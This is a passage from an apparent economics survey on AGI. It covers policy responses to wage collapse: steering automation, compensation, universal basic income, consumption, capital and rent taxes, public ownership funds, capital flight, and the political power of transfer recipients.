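The three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so a government that waited to see which one it was in would have perhaps two years left before 2030. Public research funding works too slowly for that, since a project has to produce a technology and firms have to adopt it before wages change. The 2021 draft suggests that governments act once an innovation's effects are clear. Waiting for that would also use up much of the time, unless a credible commitment to act changed what companies built beforehand.

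Steering how firms use AI could work faster than steering what researchers invent. Korinek and colleagues report that about half of the use of Anthropic's Claude through its chat service looks like automation, compared with about three quarters through its developer interface. The same models can therefore assist people or replace them, depending on how companies deploy them. A tax on automated use could take effect within a year or two, if officials could distinguish automation from assistance. That will become harder as workers hand longer tasks to AI agents and check only the results.

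Critics focus on what officials can know. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI*, an essay against steering, points out that even inventors rarely foresee how people will use their inventions. The inventor of the laser called it "a solution seeking a problem" in 1964. Supporters of steering often want to discourage "so-so" technologies such as self-checkout machines, which displace workers without raising productivity much. To identify one, officials would have to predict how it would affect the firm using it, that firm's suppliers and customers, and later inventions that build on it. Large AI companies know more than their regulators and could shape the rules to keep out competitors.

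The essay's main historical example is the mechanical telephone switch, which displaced many American women working as operators. They were less likely to be working years later, and many who found work earned less. But later generations of young women found jobs in other sectors without a large fall in wages, and the switches led to modern digital networks. The Economic Innovation Group concludes that governments should have helped the operators and left the technology alone.

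This is a good argument against picking technologies one at a time, and it applies well before AGI. A broad measure such as lower taxes on labor avoids much of the difficulty, because officials don't have to predict what each invention will do. The telephone example is less reassuring about the long run. The next generation of women did well because other employers still needed people. Under full substitution, employers would hire people only at a wage no higher than the cost of a machine.

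## What follows for redistribution

Korinek and Stiglitz proposed steering because governments find large transfers hard to sustain. Under full substitution, most people would depend on such transfers because few own enough capital to live on. Korinek and Juelfs cite 2019 figures showing that 47% of American families owned no stocks, even indirectly, and that the median family's net worth equaled only about two years of income.

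AGI would make redistribution easier in some ways. There would be more output to share, and governments could worry less about discouraging work, because work would add little to output. But it would not create the political will to tax the owners of machines, and it would not spread ownership more widely or provide a way to share income between countries.

### When the winners can compensate the losers

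In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) ask when a new technology can make everyone better off. With perfect markets, it always can if transfers cost nothing, and it still can if they waste little enough. If they waste too much, workers lose and have good reason to oppose the technology.

Korinek and Stiglitz think of compensation as insurance. People who didn't yet know whether they would be workers or innovators would agree that the winners should pay the losers. Nobody can buy this insurance, partly because it is hard to write a contract about something that hasn't been invented yet, so governments have to provide it.

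At the starting values in Korinek and Suh's model, if AGI arrives and the capital stock stays the same, workers' income falls from 1.40 to 0.50, a loss of 0.90. Capital owners' income rises from 0.74 to 2.30, a gain of 1.56. The government could therefore waste up to 42% of what it collected from the owners and still leave nobody worse off than before.

Korinek argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that a "small sliver" of AGI's output would be enough to compensate workers. But at first, the 0.90 needed to compensate them would be 32% of output. That share would fall below 4% once capital had grown tenfold, which takes about 14 years at the model's long-run growth rate of 18%. Redistribution would therefore be hardest just after wages collapsed.

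The 2017 paper also suggests what to tax if machines replace workers perfectly. People can then keep building machines until something else, such as land, becomes scarce. The gains go to the owners of the scarce resource, and taxing it does not reduce its supply. The strongest form of the objection to steering depends on such a scarcity, which also gives the government something to tax. But the revenue might come late. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources account for less than 5% of income today and may take a long time to account for much more.

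### Phasing out work

Korinek and Juelfs imagine a planner who cares equally about everyone and can assign work and income freely. The planner gives everyone the same income, because an extra dollar does the most good for whoever has least. People work only if their productivity exceeds

w̄ = v′(1) / (u′(c̄ − c₀) × F)

Here v′(1) is the value of the first bit of leisure a person gives up, and u′ is the benefit of one more dollar when everyone consumes c̄ and needs c₀ to survive. F is the output that one more unit of labor adds. The threshold rises as machines make people richer, because an extra dollar then does less good, and as labor loses value, because F falls.

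Suppose work is worthwhile only for people who could produce at least half of average consumption by working full time. Someone who can produce $40,000 should work if average consumption is $60,000, but should stop if machines raise the average to $100,000.

In the planner's solution, the least productive people stop working first because they give up as much leisure as anyone else but produce less. They end up better off than those who keep working, since everyone consumes the same amount. Many welfare systems instead require people with low productivity to work. The planner's solution is an ideal because a real government can't see what each person could produce, so productive people might hide their abilities to avoid work. That problem shrinks as labor loses value.

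The answer changes when work provides more than income. Korinek and Juelfs define a payment that would leave a person indifferent between keeping a job and giving it up. For people who dislike their jobs, this payment is less than the wage, so society could automate the job and share the savings with them. For people who get enough meaning or company from work, it is more than the wage, and some should keep working even if their labor is worth nothing. Korinek and Juelfs place most employees in the first group because surveys find that 65% of American employees are not engaged at work. Those surveys don't measure what people would accept to leave, so that group could be much smaller.

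Work also affects other people, and workers may misjudge what it does for them. If a job gives other people benefits worth $1,000 a year, such as social ties or political stability, and gives the worker $2,000 in benefits that the worker overlooks, the best subsidy is $3,000 a year. This reason for supporting jobs can still hold after wages collapse. But work can also harm other people, as when commuters slow each other down or people work long hours to compete for status.

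Korinek and Juelfs expect that society could eventually provide these benefits without work. They point out that retirement, unlike unemployment, makes people happier on average, and credit the customs and sense of achievement that surround it. Retirees often have savings and choose when to stop working, so younger people who lost their jobs might not fare as well. Korinek and Juelfs accept that governments might support jobs during the transition, but in the long run they prefer an income that doesn't depend on working.

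### A universal income that starts small

In 2022, paying every American $1,000 a month would have used almost all federal revenue, and existing programs reach poor people at lower cost. Korinek and Juelfs therefore propose a universal income that starts small and grows in line with non-labor income. Korinek called it a "seed UBI" in *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future* (2023), a statement to a US Senate forum, and a "Seed Universal Income" in an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking. The small payments would get a payment system running before people needed it.

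The growth rule keeps the payment at a fixed fraction of non-labor income, so its later size depends on the starting amount. If non-labor income rises from 40% of output to nearly all of it while output grows tenfold, the payment grows about 25-fold. A payment that starts at $40 a month, which would cost about 4% of federal revenue, would grow to $1,000 a month, while one that starts at $1 would grow to only $25.

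The rule would also respond slowly. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, non-labor income is about 81% higher than it would be without AI, so $40 a month would become just over $72. That would replace little of an office worker's lost salary, and unemployment insurance would have to cover most of the rest. In his Senate statement, Korinek also suggests tying benefits to the pace of automation, which could raise them sooner.

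Public ownership is an alternative. Korinek and Juelfs cite a 2021 proposal by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for large companies to give shares to a public fund that pays every citizen a yearly dividend. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, discuss three similar arrangements:

- A sovereign wealth fund invests public money in AI companies.
- Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises in advance to share exceptional profits.
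- Universal basic capital gives everyone shares in AI companies.

All three pay little if AI disappoints and a lot if it transforms the economy, so they work as insurance. But a fund that buys shares at market prices needs money now, and share prices may already reflect high hopes for AI. A fund that takes shares without paying in effect taxes their current owners. Michael Tubbs, a former mayor of Stockton, California, made a moral case for a public stake, telling The New Republic that everyone should own one because everyone's data and experience created AI's value.

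### Who pays taxes once wages shrink

American governments collect about 25% of GDP in taxes, much of it from wages. Korinek and Lockwood derive the largest fraction of output that a tax on labor can raise:

s / (1 + εs)

Here s is the labor share and ε measures how strongly people change their hours when their pay changes. If ε is 0.5, a tax on labor can raise at most 46% of output when the labor share is 60%. Once the labor share falls below about 29%, even the highest-yielding tax on labor would raise less than American governments collect from all taxes today.

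Korinek and Lockwood distinguish two stages. In the first, labor loses its importance but people still consume most of what the economy produces. The main tax should then fall on consumption, because a constant consumption tax does not discourage saving. If someone saves $100 at 5% interest for 30 years, it grows to $432. A 40% tax on each year's interest reduces that to $243, whereas a constant consumption tax takes the same fraction whether the person spends the money now or later.

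A consumption tax also taxes wealth when its owners spend it. Suppose people live only on capital and the government shares the revenue equally. With a 100% tax on purchases, each person consumes half of what their own wealth would have bought plus half of the average. With a 900% tax, the fractions are 10% and 90%. Evasion would limit how high the rate could go, and a tax on the ordinary return to capital could then supplement the consumption tax.

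Korinek and Lockwood would also tax rents, which are returns above what it takes to get someone to invest, such as income from land, radio spectrum and monopoly power. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) finds that AI profits could in principle finance a basic income even if no new jobs appeared, and more easily if a few firms dominate. Competition would leave less profit to tax, but customers would gain from lower prices.

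During this first stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax a robot that cleans someone's home but not one that works in a factory, because taxing factory robots discourages investment. The robot tax in Korinek and Stiglitz's 2025 model therefore applies mainly before labor loses its value.

In the second stage, AI systems reinvest most of what they produce or use it for their own purposes, so a tax on human consumption does not reach that output. This could happen if AI systems acted independently or if their few owners already had all they wanted to consume. The government would then have to tax the systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because a larger harvest now means a smaller tree later. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%.

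Suppose AI capital of 100 grows to 120 in a year. A 4% tax takes 4.8 and lets the capital grow by 15.2%, while a 10% tax takes 12 and lets it grow by 8%. After about 15 years, the lower tax raises more revenue each year. The 4% figure also depends on how steady people want their consumption to be over time. If people are just as patient but prefer steadier consumption, Korinek and Lockwood get about 11% at the same growth rate. They also assume that a government could still collect taxes from AI systems that owned all the capital, which may be the hardest condition to meet.

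Korinek and Lockwood see one lasting use for steering in both stages, which is to make the goods people consume relatively cheaper. Cheaper food or housing would raise the value of every transfer, even if labor were worth nothing.

### How the proposals compare

Growiec and colleagues compare redistributive policies in three scenarios. If AI remains a tool, scarce human thinking limits growth, and inequality rises for a time before falling back toward its pre-AI level. If AI automates some essential tasks, output rises more and inequality stays high for longer, but scarce human work still limits growth eventually. If AI automates all essential tasks, computing hardware and robots limit growth instead. Capital's share of income approaches 100%, and inequality depends on who owns the capital.

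The ranking of policies is the same in all three situations. In every row of the table except the first, the government pays out the revenue as a universal basic income.

| Policy | Ownership of capital | Long-run income inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | More equal | Lower |
| Tax on capital, including computing hardware and robots | Unchanged | Lower |
| Permits to build computing hardware and robots | Unchanged | Lower |
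| Tax on land or energy | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on the output of AI models | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The choice about redistribution matters more under full automation. While people's work is essential, wages spread income widely, and universal basic capital may lower capital's share slightly. Once automation is full, only redistribution or shared ownership stops income from going to whoever already owns capital. A tax on AI output reduces inequality at first because a few companies own the leading models, but its effect fades in every situation because software becomes plentiful and earns a shrinking share of income.

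Growiec and colleagues rank taxes on capital above taxes on consumption, while Korinek and Lockwood prefer consumption taxes for the first stage. Growiec and colleagues look at whether each policy raises or lowers inequality and do not model how much investment a tax would discourage. Korinek and Lockwood include that lost investment, and it is the main reason for their preference.

### Capital flight, investment and bargaining power

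Owners can move capital abroad more easily than workers can move. Growiec and colleagues expect that without international cooperation, companies would shift profits to tax havens. A government can reduce the problem by taxing things that stay in the country, such as land and consumption. It could also base companies' contributions to a public fund on their domestic sales. Permits are harder to evade because companies buy them before they build the machines.

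None of this helps a country whose residents own few machines, because a consumption tax there can only redistribute what residents already have. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* warns that poor countries could lose the advantage of cheap labor, and that no global institution exists to compensate them. Korinek and Juelfs calculate that giving everyone in the world $100 a year would cost $790 billion, about as much as the ten most profitable companies earned in 2021. No government has both the power to collect that money and a duty to share it worldwide.

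Under full substitution, growth would depend on building more machines, so weaker investment could greatly reduce future output. If a tax reduced annual growth from 18% to 15%, output after 20 years would be about 40% lower than without the tax. But output would still have grown sixteenfold, and people without capital would gain more from a share of it than from faster growth that went only to owners. Taxes on consumption and rents would avoid much of the loss.

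Bargaining power is a harder problem because people who live on transfers do no work that employers need, so they can't strike. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their own income. Transfers strengthen workers today. Korinek and Juelfs show that when people can afford to work less, labor becomes scarcer and wages rise. Under full substitution, that effect disappears because the cost of machines sets the wage.

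People would still have votes, and pensioners in many countries have used theirs to protect their benefits. Shared ownership might be safer than a yearly payment, since a government could end it only by taking away people's property. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their shares, or ownership would become concentrated again. But a government controlled by a few owners could change property law as well as benefits, so shared ownership also depends on political power.

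### Whether institutions must come first

Some tax changes could wait until labor loses value. Korinek and Lockwood note that many countries already tax consumption heavily, and that corporate income taxes could provide a basis for taxing AI systems. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, describes the welfare state, the modern income tax and value-added taxes as responses to major economic shifts, some of which came late. So governments have rebuilt their tax systems after the economy changed, though workers still had bargaining power then.

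The case for acting early is stronger for payment systems, ownership and political commitments. A payment system takes time to build, and workers would need the largest fraction of output just after wages collapsed. Insurance also has to start before people know who will win and lose. An AI company gives up far less by promising to share a windfall it may never receive than by making the same promise once the profits are certain. Workers are also in a better position to demand a share of future capital income while employers still need them.
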